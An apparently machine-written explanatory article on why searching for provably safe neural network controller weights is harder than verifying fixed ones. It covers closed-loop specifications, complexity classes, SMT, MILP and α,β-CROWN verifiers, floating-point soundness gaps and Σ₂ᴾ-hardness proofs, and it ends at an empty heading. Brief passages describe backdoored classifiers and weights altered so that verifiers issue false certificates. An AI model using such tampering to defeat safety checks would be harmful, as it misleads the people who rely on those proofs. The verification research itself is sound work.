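# Why synthesizing safe learned controllers scales worse than verifying them

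## What is being compared when synthesis is set against verification?

A neural network controller steers a physical or simulated system. At each moment it takes in the system's state, such as the position and speed of a drone, and outputs an action, such as a rotor thrust. Engineers often train these networks by reinforcement learning, which uses automated trial and error to adjust the network's weights (its internal numbers) to increase a numerical reward. The method suits tasks where nobody can write down the right behavior by hand. But as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, a high reward comes with no formal guarantee. In a car or a robot, a rare failure can do physical harm.

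In verification, a program tries to prove that a network with fixed weights is safe in every situation the specification covers. In synthesis, the weights are still open, and a program searches for weights that make the network safe, usually together with the proof. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, who had worked on verification before they turned to synthesis, call synthesis "considerably more challenging" in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020). Whether they are right depends on how the two tasks are stated and what counts as difficulty.

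### The closed loop and its specification

A controller and the system it acts on form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state and the new state becomes the controller's next input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write this as x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), where x is the state, π is the controller and f describes how the system responds. A verifier can also check the network alone, in "open loop", and prove, for instance, that it always brakes when the gap ahead is short. But whether the car collides depends on the whole loop. A car that is still clear of an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop in time, so the dangerous action may come many steps before the crash.

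A specification states precisely what must hold and for which starting states. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses one with two parts. The "avoid" part requires that no path from a permitted starting state enters an unsafe set within a time limit. The "reach" part requires that every such path gets to a goal set within that limit. Zhao and colleagues' running example has only an avoid part. A car moving at constant speed must follow a straight line. It starts within 1 unit of the line, heading within about 11 degrees of it, and must never stray more than 5 units from the line or turn more than 90 degrees away from it. Infinitely many states meet the starting conditions, so no number of simulated drives can cover them all.

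Write θ for the weights, x for a starting state, and safe(θ, x) for the statement that the loop with weights θ, started at x, stays safe. The two tasks are then:

- **Verification**, with θ fixed: for all x, safe(θ, x).
- **Synthesis**: there is a θ such that θ performs the task and, for all x, safe(θ, x).

Synthesizing a safe controller includes the whole problem of verifying one. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) formulates synthesis as maximizing reward subject to a proof that the state stays in the safe set for the first K steps. For a fixed controller, that constraint is an ordinary set of verification problems.

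### A controller with one weight

A simple example is a system whose state is a single number, with x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t). Without control, the state grows by 20% at every step. The controller counters this growth in proportion to the state, u = −θx, where θ is called the gain. This controller is a very small neural network. The standard building block ReLU(z) outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and −θx equals −θ·ReLU(x) + θ·ReLU(−x), so one unit handles positive states and the other negative ones. The specification requires any state that starts in [−1, 1] to stay there.

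Substituting the controller into the system gives x(t+1) = (1.2 − θ)x(t). Every state in [−1, 1] stays in that interval after one step exactly when |1.2 − θ| is at most 1, and if no state can leave in one step, none can ever leave. Verifying a gain of 0.5 means computing |1.2 − 0.5| = 0.7 and checking that it is at most 1. A gain of 0.1 gives 1.1 and fails, since the state x = 1 moves to 1.1. Synthesis means solving the inequality for θ, which gives safe gains from 0.2 to 2.2.

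If the motor is weak and |u| can be at most 0.15, no gain works, because from x = 1 the strongest possible push leads to 1.2 − 0.15 = 1.05, which is outside. A verifier can reject a gain of 0.5 by finding one bad state, but a synthesis program must rule out every θ before it can report that the problem has no solution. That is easy here because every gain fails at the same state, x = 1. In a network with thousands of weights, different settings can fail at different states, and trying a million settings without success does not prove that no safe one exists.

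The weak motor also shows why the loop matters. It can hold any state up to 0.75, where the natural growth of 0.2x equals the motor's full push of 0.15. From 0.8, full power at every step only delays the exit until the ninth step. Kresse and colleagues call the set of states from which an exit can't be prevented the losing set. A controller that lets the system enter this set has already failed, even though nothing unsafe has happened yet.

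Without the clause "θ performs the task", synthesis can become trivial. If the 1.2 in the example were 0.9, the state would shrink by itself, and a network whose weights are all zero would be safe. In the original system, a gain of 0.2 is safe but leaves the state where it started, and a gain of 2.2 is safe but flips the state's sign at every step. If the task is to bring every start to within 0.1 of zero in ten steps, the acceptable gains narrow to roughly 0.41 to 1.99.

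This happens with real controllers too. Zhao and colleagues found that their learned controllers usually respected the safety constraints but could perform poorly, for example in stability, and they had to add terms and limits to the training to improve performance. Image classifiers have the same problem. For them, safety means that small changes to an image never change its label, and a classifier that gives every image the same label meets that standard. Marro and Lombardi (2023) note in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that robust training therefore usually requires a minimum accuracy on ordinary inputs.

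### What a verifier can report

A counterexample is an allowed state on which the specification fails, such as x = 1 for the gain of 0.1. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" (it has found a counterexample) or "unknown".

A verifier is sound if it never approves an unsafe network, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether a network is safe. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats a false alarm (a reported violation that isn't real) as a failure of completeness, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) treats it as a failure of soundness. Under both definitions, a property holds whenever a sound verifier reports a proof of it, which is the important part for safety.

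The one-weight controller shows how a verifier can be sound and still fail to settle an easy case. Let the gain be 1, so that the true next state is 0.2x and lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose a crude verifier bounds 1.2x between −1.2 and 1.2, separately bounds u between −1 and 1, and adds the two to get a range from −2.2 to 2.2. That range is correct but too wide to prove safety, because bounding the terms separately ignores the fact that u always opposes x. The verifier therefore returns "unknown". If it cuts the interval [−1, 1] into four equal pieces and repeats the calculation on each, every piece passes. Splitting a problem until the bounds are tight enough is called branch and bound, and the leading complete verifiers rely on it.

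Failing to certify a controller does not show that it is unsafe. A proof has limits too, because it usually concerns exact real numbers, while the deployed network runs on rounded ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a problem this causes. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and the judges would have to accept both. In 2026 the organizers began to require that the input of a counterexample satisfy the specification exactly.

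Falsification looks for failures without trying to prove safety. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* defines it as finding disturbances in the environment that make the system fail, typically in a simulator. Finding a failure proves the system unsafe, but a search that finds none does not prove it safe. For example, a gain of 0.19 is unsafe, but only about 1% of starting states leave the interval in the first step, so a test of one step from each of 100 random starts has a 37% chance of finding no failure. Falsification does work on systems far too large for proof, which is why the Stanford AI Lab describes black-box testing as trading formal guarantees for scalability.

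### Complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. A tax office can illustrate the classes that matter here.

**P** contains the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. Calculating one person's bill from a tax form and running a controller on one state are both in P.

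**NP** contains the questions where a "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check, even if the proof is hard to find. For example, if a tax office drafts a new form, it might ask whether any taxpayer would get a different bill from the new form than from the old one. If somebody names such a taxpayer, two calculations confirm it. Whether a network has a counterexample is the same kind of question.

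In **coNP**, by contrast, a "no" has a short proof. An example is the question of whether the two forms give the same bill to every possible taxpayer. One taxpayer with two different bills proves that they don't, but nobody knows a short way to prove in general that they do. Verification is a question of this type.

The class **Σ₂ᴾ** (read "sigma-two-P") contains questions of the form "is there a y such that for all z", followed by a condition that is quick to check. An example is whether there is a one-page tax form that gives every possible taxpayer the same bill as the current one. A proposed form does not by itself prove that the answer is yes, because someone must still compare it with the current form for every taxpayer. Synthesis has this form, and Marro and Lombardi proved that one version of it, finding weights that make a classifier robust, is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᴾ.

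The **polynomial hierarchy** is the series of classes that results from adding more layers of "there is" and "for all". Chess problems are layered in the same way. "White mates in two" means that there is a move such that for every reply there is a move that mates. A chessboard is small enough to try every line, but the classes concern questions where the number of options in each layer can grow exponentially.

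A question of the form "there is a θ such that for all x" can be easy, as in the one-weight example, which a line of algebra solves. The form places a question in Σ₂ᴾ only if θ and x have short descriptions and it is quick to check whether a given θ is safe starting from a given x, for example with a short simulation.

Complexity theorists believe that the levels of the hierarchy are all different. If so, even a machine that solved every NP problem instantly could not solve the hardest Σ₂ᴾ problems efficiently. Nobody has proved this, and if P equaled NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse into P and this theoretical gap between synthesis and verification would disappear. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) presents as the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP remained open, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve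 been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in it at 96%. He had earlier lowered it from 97% to 95% after the two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a standard NP-complete problem (one as hard as any in NP) needs exponential time. "Hard" here therefore means that no polynomial-time method is known or expected, not that the time must grow exponentially.

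### Three meanings of "scales worse"

The claim that synthesis scales worse than verification can be about **worst-case complexity**, which is how hard the hardest instances of each problem become as they grow, whatever the software or hardware. Such a result is permanent if the underlying conjectures hold, but it may have little to do with the networks people train. Marro and Lombardi's proof uses networks constructed to encode logical formulas, regardless of how often similar networks arise. They expect the gap to appear in practice too, because "there is, for all" problems in logic are much harder for existing solvers than plain "there is" problems, but this is a conjecture for neural networks.

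**Measured computing time** comes from experiments. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, an instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. Tools run on cloud machines of equal cost and get no bonus for finishing early, so the scores reflect how many problems a tool can settle within the time limit. Synthesis is harder to time fairly, because a fair total includes training, every call to a verifier and the runs that failed. A timeout in verification leaves one network undecided, while a timeout in synthesis leaves open whether any acceptable network exists.

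People most readily quote the size of the largest system handled, which can be measured by the number of neurons, state variables or steps. Progress on one of these need not carry over to another. Akinwande and colleagues write that verifiers for single networks scale to large ones on graphics processors, while closed-loop tools do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems. Wu and colleagues measure the scale of their synthesis method mainly by the number of steps, and report verified horizons up to ten times longer than those of earlier methods.

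Comparing network sizes across the two tasks is especially risky because the person doing synthesis chooses the network. Zhao and colleagues' car controller has one hidden layer of five neurons, which was enough to keep the car near its line. A verifier has to work with whatever network someone else trained, which may be large for reasons unrelated to safety.

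## How do SMT, MILP and bound-propagation tools verify a fixed network?

Most neural network verifiers rely on SMT, MILP or bound propagation, and many now combine them. A network with two neurons is enough to show how each method works:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

The first neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network therefore computes the absolute value |x|, and its largest output on this interval is 1. The property to prove is that the output stays below 1.5, so a counterexample would be an x in the interval with an output of 1.5 or more.

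The graph of a ReLU has two straight pieces, an inactive one where the output is 0 and an active one where it equals the input. If a neuron's input has the same sign for every allowed x, only one piece applies and the neuron is linear. If its input can have either sign, the ReLU is undecided. Both neurons in the example are undecided, since their inputs range from −1 to 1. A network with n undecided ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of pieces. Each combination is an easy linear problem, so the difficulty comes from their number. No known method avoids this growth in every case, because finding a counterexample is NP-complete, but the tools avoid much of it in practice.

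SMT, MILP and bound-propagation tools all benefit from the weights being fixed. A fixed weight times an unknown input is linear, so the ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the network. In synthesis the weights are unknown too, which makes their products with unknown inputs nonlinear. The linear solvers inside SMT and MILP tools cannot handle these products directly.

### SMT: repair first, split late

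An SMT solver combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. To prove a property, it searches for a counterexample and shows that none exists. General-purpose solvers split each ReLU into two cases, active or inactive, and can end up checking all 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs directly.

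Simplex starts by giving every variable a value, even if some values break the constraints, and then repairs the violations one at a time. Reluplex also lets a neuron's output temporarily disagree with its input. In the example, let p be the output of the first neuron and q the output of the second. A counterexample needs p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(−x) and p + q ≥ 1.5. Starting with every variable at 0, the search could go as follows:

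1. The sum p + q is too small, so the program raises p to 1.5.
2. Now p no longer equals ReLU(x), which is 0. The program raises x to match, but x cannot go above 1, so p can be at most 1.
3. With p at 1, q has to be 0.5. That requires x = −0.5, but then p should be 0. Each repair breaks the other neuron.
4. After several failed repairs, the program splits the problem into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. If x ≥ 0, then q = 0 and the sum is x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then p = 0 and the sum is −x, which is also at most 1.

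Neither case can reach 1.5, so the property holds. Splitting on one ReLU also fixed the phase of the other, so the program checked two cases instead of the four it would have needed if it had split on both. If the question were whether the output can reach 0.5, the program could answer without splitting, by setting p and x to 0.5 and finding that q = 0 fits. Katz and colleagues walk through such a search on a network of the same shape.

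Their implementation split on a ReLU only after five attempts to repair it. They tested it on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often decided all the others, because each split narrowed the possible values of other neurons. When two cases contradicted each other, the program could trace the conflict to an earlier split and undo several splits at once.

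On eight simple queries, Reluplex found every answer within 93 seconds, while none of four general SMT solvers answered more than two in four hours. Harder properties still took a long time. Proving one of them for 41 of the networks took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. The running time depends mainly on how many ReLUs need a split, since each split can double the remaining work.

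Instead of repairing ReLUs one at a time, Reluplex's successor, Marabou, adds up how far the current values are from satisfying all the ReLUs and searches for values that bring the total to zero (Wu, Isac and colleagues, *Marabou 2.0*, 2024). In the example, the total is p + q − |x|, which can't fall below 0.5 because p + q must be at least 1.5 and |x| is at most 1. When Marabou has to split, it picks the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total.

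Marabou can also produce a certificate when it proves a property. The certificate is a tree of the cases it examined, and each branch ends with arithmetic showing that its case is impossible. In the case x ≥ 0, p = x, q = 0 and x ≤ 1 together give p + q ≤ 1, which contradicts p + q ≥ 1.5. A separate program can check the arithmetic without repeating the search.

### MILP: one binary variable per undecided ReLU

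Mixed-integer linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each undecided ReLU a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. If the neuron's input z lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, these constraints describe its output y exactly:

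- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a is 1, the last line becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z forces y to equal z. When a is 0, the second line forces y to be 0. Neurons that are always active or always inactive don't need such a variable.

In the example, both neurons have limits of −1 and 1. With a for the first neuron and b for the second, the whole problem is to maximize p + q subject to:

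- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- p ≥ 0, p ≥ x, p ≤ a, p ≤ x + 1 − a
- q ≥ 0, q ≥ −x, q ≤ b, q ≤ −x + 1 − b
- a and b are each 0 or 1

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 restricts x to the positive side and gives a maximum of 1. The reverse setting gives a maximum of 1 on the negative side. If a and b are equal, x and the output must both be 0. The overall maximum is therefore 1, which proves the property with a margin of 0.5.

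A solver usually avoids trying every setting by first letting a and b take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program it can solve quickly. The maximum of this relaxed problem is at least the true maximum, so the proof is complete if the relaxed maximum is below 1.5. Here, adding p ≤ a to p ≤ x + 1 − a gives p ≤ (x + 1)/2. Similarly, q ≤ (1 − x)/2, so p + q ≤ 1 and the solver proves the property without branching.

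That works only because the limits on each neuron are tight. With limits of −10 and 10, the constraints would still be correct, but the relaxed problem would allow p + q to reach 10. Unless the solver tightened the limits itself, it would have to try both values of a and, for each, both values of b, solving seven linear programs instead of one.

Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on a classifier of handwritten digits. Their method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced each neuron's lower and upper limits with a symmetric pair, set by whichever limit was farther from zero, the average rose to 4,598 seconds. Most of that time went into computing the neurons' limits, but the final search also slowed from 0.08 to 133 seconds.

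Computing tight limits takes time too, so the verifier begins with a quick, rough calculation for each neuron. If this shows that the neuron is always active or always inactive, the verifier moves on, because a tighter limit would not simplify the problem further. Otherwise it solves linear programs to narrow the limits.

Verification time depends more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with 4,804 ReLUs each that differed only in how they had been trained. The one with an average of 121 undecided ReLUs per image took 3.5 seconds to verify, and the one with 546 took 136 seconds. A network ten times larger, with 312 undecided ReLUs, took 46 seconds.

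An exact method can also find failures that a search for counterexamples misses. On the faster of those two classifiers, a standard attack found harmful changes to 4.11% of the test images. The MILP solver found them for 4.38% and proved that no allowed change was harmful for the rest.

### Bound propagation: from intervals to α,β-CROWN

Bound propagation works layer by layer, computing guaranteed limits on each layer's outputs from the limits on its inputs. The simplest version uses intervals. Since x lies between −1 and 1, both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5. As with the one-weight controller, bounding the terms separately ignores that both depend on the same x.

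Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which keeps track of that dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines. For an undecided ReLU with input z between l and u:

- the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph
- the lower line is αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1

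In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and (1 − x)/2 for the second. When CROWN adds them, x cancels and the upper bound is 1, which is exact. The relaxed MILP produced the same lines, but CROWN gets them from a formula instead of a solver.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backward from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer and replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. This gives a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier, and CROWN repeats the step until only the inputs are left. The largest value of a linear expression over a box of inputs is easy to compute, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range gives the higher value. In 2018, the computation took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

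The choice of slopes for the lower lines can greatly affect how tight the bound is. If α is 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the lower bound on the output is x, which can be as low as −1. If both slopes are equal, the x terms cancel and the lower bound is 0, the true minimum. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so a program can improve the slopes in small steps, as in neural network training, and stop at any point. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes a verifier that uses this method, now known as α-CROWN, and reports speedups of up to five times over earlier tools.

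If the bounds are still too loose, the program can use branch and bound. Splitting the example's input range at x = 0 makes even the interval method exact. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron lies between 0 and 1 and the second is 0, so the sum is at most 1. The other half gives the same bound.

Splits are harder to use in a larger network. Suppose the program splits on a neuron deep inside the network and considers the case where its input is positive. That condition can rule out many combinations of network inputs without narrowing the range of any single one, and basic CROWN cannot take it into account. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) solves this problem by adding a penalty term with an adjustable strength, β.

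In the two-neuron network, suppose the program's current lower bound on the output is x for the half where x ≥ 0. Without using that restriction, the bound is the minimum of x over the whole interval, which is −1. Subtracting a penalty βx, with β ≥ 0, can only lower the bound where x ≥ 0, so the minimum of x − βx over the whole interval is still a valid lower bound for that half. With β = 1, that minimum is 0, which is exact. As with α, every permitted value of β gives a valid bound, so the program can adjust β to find the tightest one.

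The penalty also lets the program detect impossible cases. In the example, x < 0 and −x < 0 cannot both be true, so no input makes both neurons inactive. Wang and colleagues show that plain CROWN with branch and bound can miss such contradictions and is therefore not complete, while their version is complete for ReLU networks.

This method is the core of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition. It can verify much more than plain CROWN. On a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, CROWN proved 16% of the test images safe from small changes, while β-CROWN with splitting proved 69.9% safe. No sound verifier could have exceeded 84.2%, because attacks succeeded on the remaining images. Loose bounds are therefore the main limitation of bound propagation. Each pass through the network takes little compute, but looser bounds require more splits and so more passes.

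### Splitting on inputs or on neurons

A verifier can split the range of an input or split a neuron into its active and inactive cases. In the example, splitting at x = 0 does both. Splitting at x = 0.1 helps less, because the interval method then gives an upper bound of 1.1 for the output on the left piece. This proves that the output stays below 1.5, but not that it never exceeds 1.

Splitting an input's range narrows the limits on many neurons at once and works with any kind of network, but the number of resulting boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving every input's range gives 32 boxes for 5 inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ for a small image with 784 pixels. Splitting on neurons avoids this growth, but each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases.

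When Marabou divides a problem among several processors, it splits on inputs by default only if the network has ten or fewer of them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyRAT splits on inputs for small problems and on neurons for large ReLU networks, while CORA splits on both at once. Input splitting is therefore a good fit for a controller that takes in a few measurements, such as position and speed, but not for one that takes in camera images.

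### Why bound propagation runs well on GPUs

A graphics processor (GPU) is fastest when it applies the same operation to many numbers at once. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and a program can process many subproblems in one batch. Linear programming solvers are harder to speed up this way. In the simplex method, for example, each step depends on the result of the previous one.

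In results that Wang and colleagues collected for one image classifier, a verifier based on linear programming examined an average of about 1,000 subproblems per property in 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN examined about 208,000 in 118 seconds and timed out on 3%. Despite this speed, β-CROWN's bound equals the one from linear programming when α and β take their best values and both methods use the same limits on the neurons inside the network. β-CROWN can also tighten those limits, which often gives it the better bound.

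MILP and SMT techniques are still useful, and the leading tools use each other's methods. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses MILP for smaller networks and gives the solver the tight bounds it has already computed. Marabou runs CROWN-style bound propagation at every step of its search and has an optional MILP mode, because MILP and SMT solvers tend to do well on different problems.

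### Rounding in the deployed program

Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds the result of almost every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding matters both in the verifier's calculations and in the running network.

Rounding inside the verifier is the easier problem. A bound-propagation tool can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always stays between them. Reluplex lacked this protection. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it was too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

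Even a verifier that makes no rounding errors can be wrong about the deployed network, because it analyzes a real-number version and the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, the order of operations can change the result. With 32-bit numbers, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, but subtracting first gives 1. The order varies between chips and software libraries, and can change from one run to the next.

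Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that correct bounds for a network computed with real numbers may not contain the deployed network's output. They built networks to exploit this gap, and none of the verifiers they tested was sound for the deployed versions. Their results suggest that bound propagation can be sound if the deployed program always runs the same way and the verifier copies its precision, rounding and order of operations.

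Rounding errors seem to have little effect on verification when nobody has tampered with the network. Murray searched for false certificates, cases where a verifier that assumes real-number arithmetic had proved small changes to an image harmless, but one of those changes altered the 32-bit network's output. In three normally trained image classifiers, the search found them only for changes of about two millionths or less, and found none at the sizes people normally test, between 0.141 and 0.3. When Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, false certificates appeared at those sizes too, although the classifiers stayed almost as accurate as before. A proof about real numbers is therefore much weaker evidence when the network comes from someone with a reason to cheat.

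A safety margin helps if it is larger than the possible rounding error. The two-neuron network has a margin of 0.5 below the limit of 1.5, but a claim that a larger network's output never exceeds its exact maximum would leave no room for rounding. Murray calculates a separate bound on the rounding error and requires a margin larger than that bound. This worked with little loss on most of the networks tested. A method that overestimates rounding errors can lose most of its proofs, as happened to GPUPoly, an existing tool that accounts for rounding, on most of Murray's 32-bit image classifiers.

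Another approach is to verify the program code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) gives an example of a property that is true for real numbers but false in code. The function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999.

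Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs, which ranged from single functions to complete networks. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no verdict on the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Tools that model the deployed arithmetic precisely are therefore far behind tools that assume real numbers. Counterexamples carry over to code more easily. Manino and colleagues translated 208 competition problems with known violations into C and reproduced the violation in all but two.

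The 2026 competition's stricter rule for the inputs of counterexamples did not cover the outputs, which also contain rounding errors. To check the outputs, the organizers ran each submitted input through the network with a fixed version of one software library. If the output violated the property, the counterexample counted as correct. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still got full points, but the organizers did not count this against tools that had proved the property.

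For example, the claim that the two-neuron network's output always stays below 1.00005 is true. A tool that submitted x = 1 as a counterexample would still get full points, because the output of 1 is within 0.0001 of a violation, and a tool that proved the claim would lose no points. An input of x = 1.00005 would not count, because it lies outside the allowed interval. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run also rounds its results, so a counterexample very close to the limit can be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

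## Why is finding safe weights harder in the worst case than checking given ones?

Marro and Lombardi proved that putting "there is" before a verifier's "for all" question makes the problem harder for one kind of safety, the robustness of classifiers. A classifier is robust at an input if no small change to that input changes its label. A controller that picks from a list of actions, such as braking or not braking, is also a classifier, and its robustness means that a little sensor noise never changes the action.

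### Turning a formula into a network

The satisfiability problem, SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. For example, (b or c) and (not b or not c) is true when b is true and c is false. SAT is the standard NP-complete problem. If ReLU networks can compute any such formula, then finding a small change to an input that alters the network's label (attacking the network) is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

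With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" is simply 1 − x. The other two operations need a switch, which Marro and Lombardi build from two ReLUs:

step₁(z) = (ReLU(z + μ) − ReLU(z)) / μ

The output is 1 if z is at least 0, and 0 if z is at most −μ. In between, it rises in a straight line. Marro and Lombardi assume that inputs have a limited number of digits, as digital images do, so they can choose μ small enough that no value ever falls in between. The two operations are then:

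- x and y = step₁(x + y − 2)
- x or y = step₁(x + y − 1)

If x is 1 and y is 0, the values inside the brackets are −1 and 0, so "and" gives 0 and "or" gives 1. The second formula appears in the paper without the −1, which would make "or" true even when x and y are both false, so the proof needs the version above.

The attack problem has one network input for each variable in the formula. At the starting input, every value is 0.5, and the attacker may change each value by up to 0.5, so the attacker can choose any values from 0 to 1. A value above 0.5 counts as true and any other value as false. The network outputs label 1 if the formula is true and label 0 if it is false, except that the starting input always gets label 0, even if the formula is true when every variable is false.

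For the formula above, the input (0.9, 0.2) gets label 1, so it is a successful attack. For "b and not b", no input gets label 1, so the network is robust. In general, an attack exists exactly when the formula can be made true. A proposed attack is quick to check by running the network once, so the problem is in NP. Finding an attack is therefore NP-complete, and proving that none exists is coNP-complete. Katz and colleagues had already shown this for more general properties of ReLU networks, and Marro and Lombardi showed that robustness at a single input is no easier in the worst case.

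Verification stays in coNP even without the limit on digits. If inputs can be any real numbers, a counterexample might have endless digits and could not serve as a short proof. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) instead uses a short proof that lists the active ReLUs and the part of the specification that fails. A linear program can then quickly confirm that some input fits the list.

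### Adding the search for weights

In the second theorem, some of the network's weights are adjustable. An instance consists of an input x, a distance ε, a network f with adjustable weights θ, and a quick test v that determines which weights are allowed. The question is whether the following is true:

There is a θ such that v(θ) = 1 and, for all x′ within ε of x, f(θ, x′) = f(θ, x).

The theorem as printed has "implies" instead of "and" after v(θ) = 1, but its proof uses "and". The difference matters because an implication with a false premise counts as true, so with "implies", any forbidden θ would make the whole statement true.

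This problem is in Σ₂ᴾ because θ and x′ both have short descriptions and every condition on them is quick to check. Marro and Lombardi show that it is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᴾ by starting from one that Larry Stockmeyer proved complete for that class in 1976. That problem is to decide whether a formula R with two groups of variables has a setting of the first group that makes R false for every setting of the second.

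The construction reuses the network from the attack problem, but the adjustable weights now supply the first group of variables and the inputs supply the second. The test v allows only weights of 0 or 1. The "and" and "or" operations add these weights as constants alongside the inputs, and all other weights in the network are fixed. As before, the starting input always has label 0, and any other input has label 1 exactly when R is true. A choice of weights is therefore robust if and only if it makes R false for every input.

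Two formulas with a single weight a and a single input variable b show both possible outcomes:

| Formula R | Weight | R if b is false | R if b is true | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a or b) and (a or not b) | a = 0 | false | false | yes |
| (a or b) and (a or not b) | a = 1 | true | true | no |
| (a or b) and (not a or not b) | a = 0 | false | true | no |
| (a or b) and (not a or not b) | a = 1 | true | false | no |

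For the first formula, a = 0 is robust. With a = 1, every input except the starting one gets label 1, so even the smallest change flips the label. For the second formula, neither weight is robust, because the attacker can raise the input above 0.5 when a = 0 and lower it when a = 1.

If there are 30 weights and 30 inputs, each either true or false, verifying one choice of weights by brute force means trying about a billion input combinations. Ruling out every choice of weights the same way could take about a billion billion trials. Cleverer methods can avoid much of this work on many formulas, but no known method does so on all of them.

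### Why a fast verifier would not be enough

A program can search for safe weights by calling a verifier repeatedly. The program proposes weights, the verifier returns a counterexample, and the program looks for new weights that handle every counterexample found so far. On the second formula in the table, the program might propose a = 0 and get the counterexample "b is true". It then proposes a = 1 and gets "b is false". No weight handles both counterexamples, so the program has proved after two rounds that the problem has no solution.

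Other formulas can require far more rounds. Finding backdoors is one example. A backdoored classifier works normally until an image contains a certain patch, which forces a label that the attacker chose. Finding a backdoor means deciding whether some patch forces that label on every image containing it. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if each pixel of the patch must come from a finite list of values. If a program could always solve it with a polynomial number of calls to a verifier, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

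The same argument applies to Marro and Lombardi's problem, which is complete for the same class, and to the loop of proposals and counterexamples. In that loop, finding weights that handle a finite list of counterexamples is an NP problem, and checking the new weights is a coNP problem. Even if a computer could do both steps instantly, some instances would need more than a polynomial number of rounds, unless the hierarchy collapses. A faster verifier shortens each round but does not remove this limit.

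### The condition on the weights

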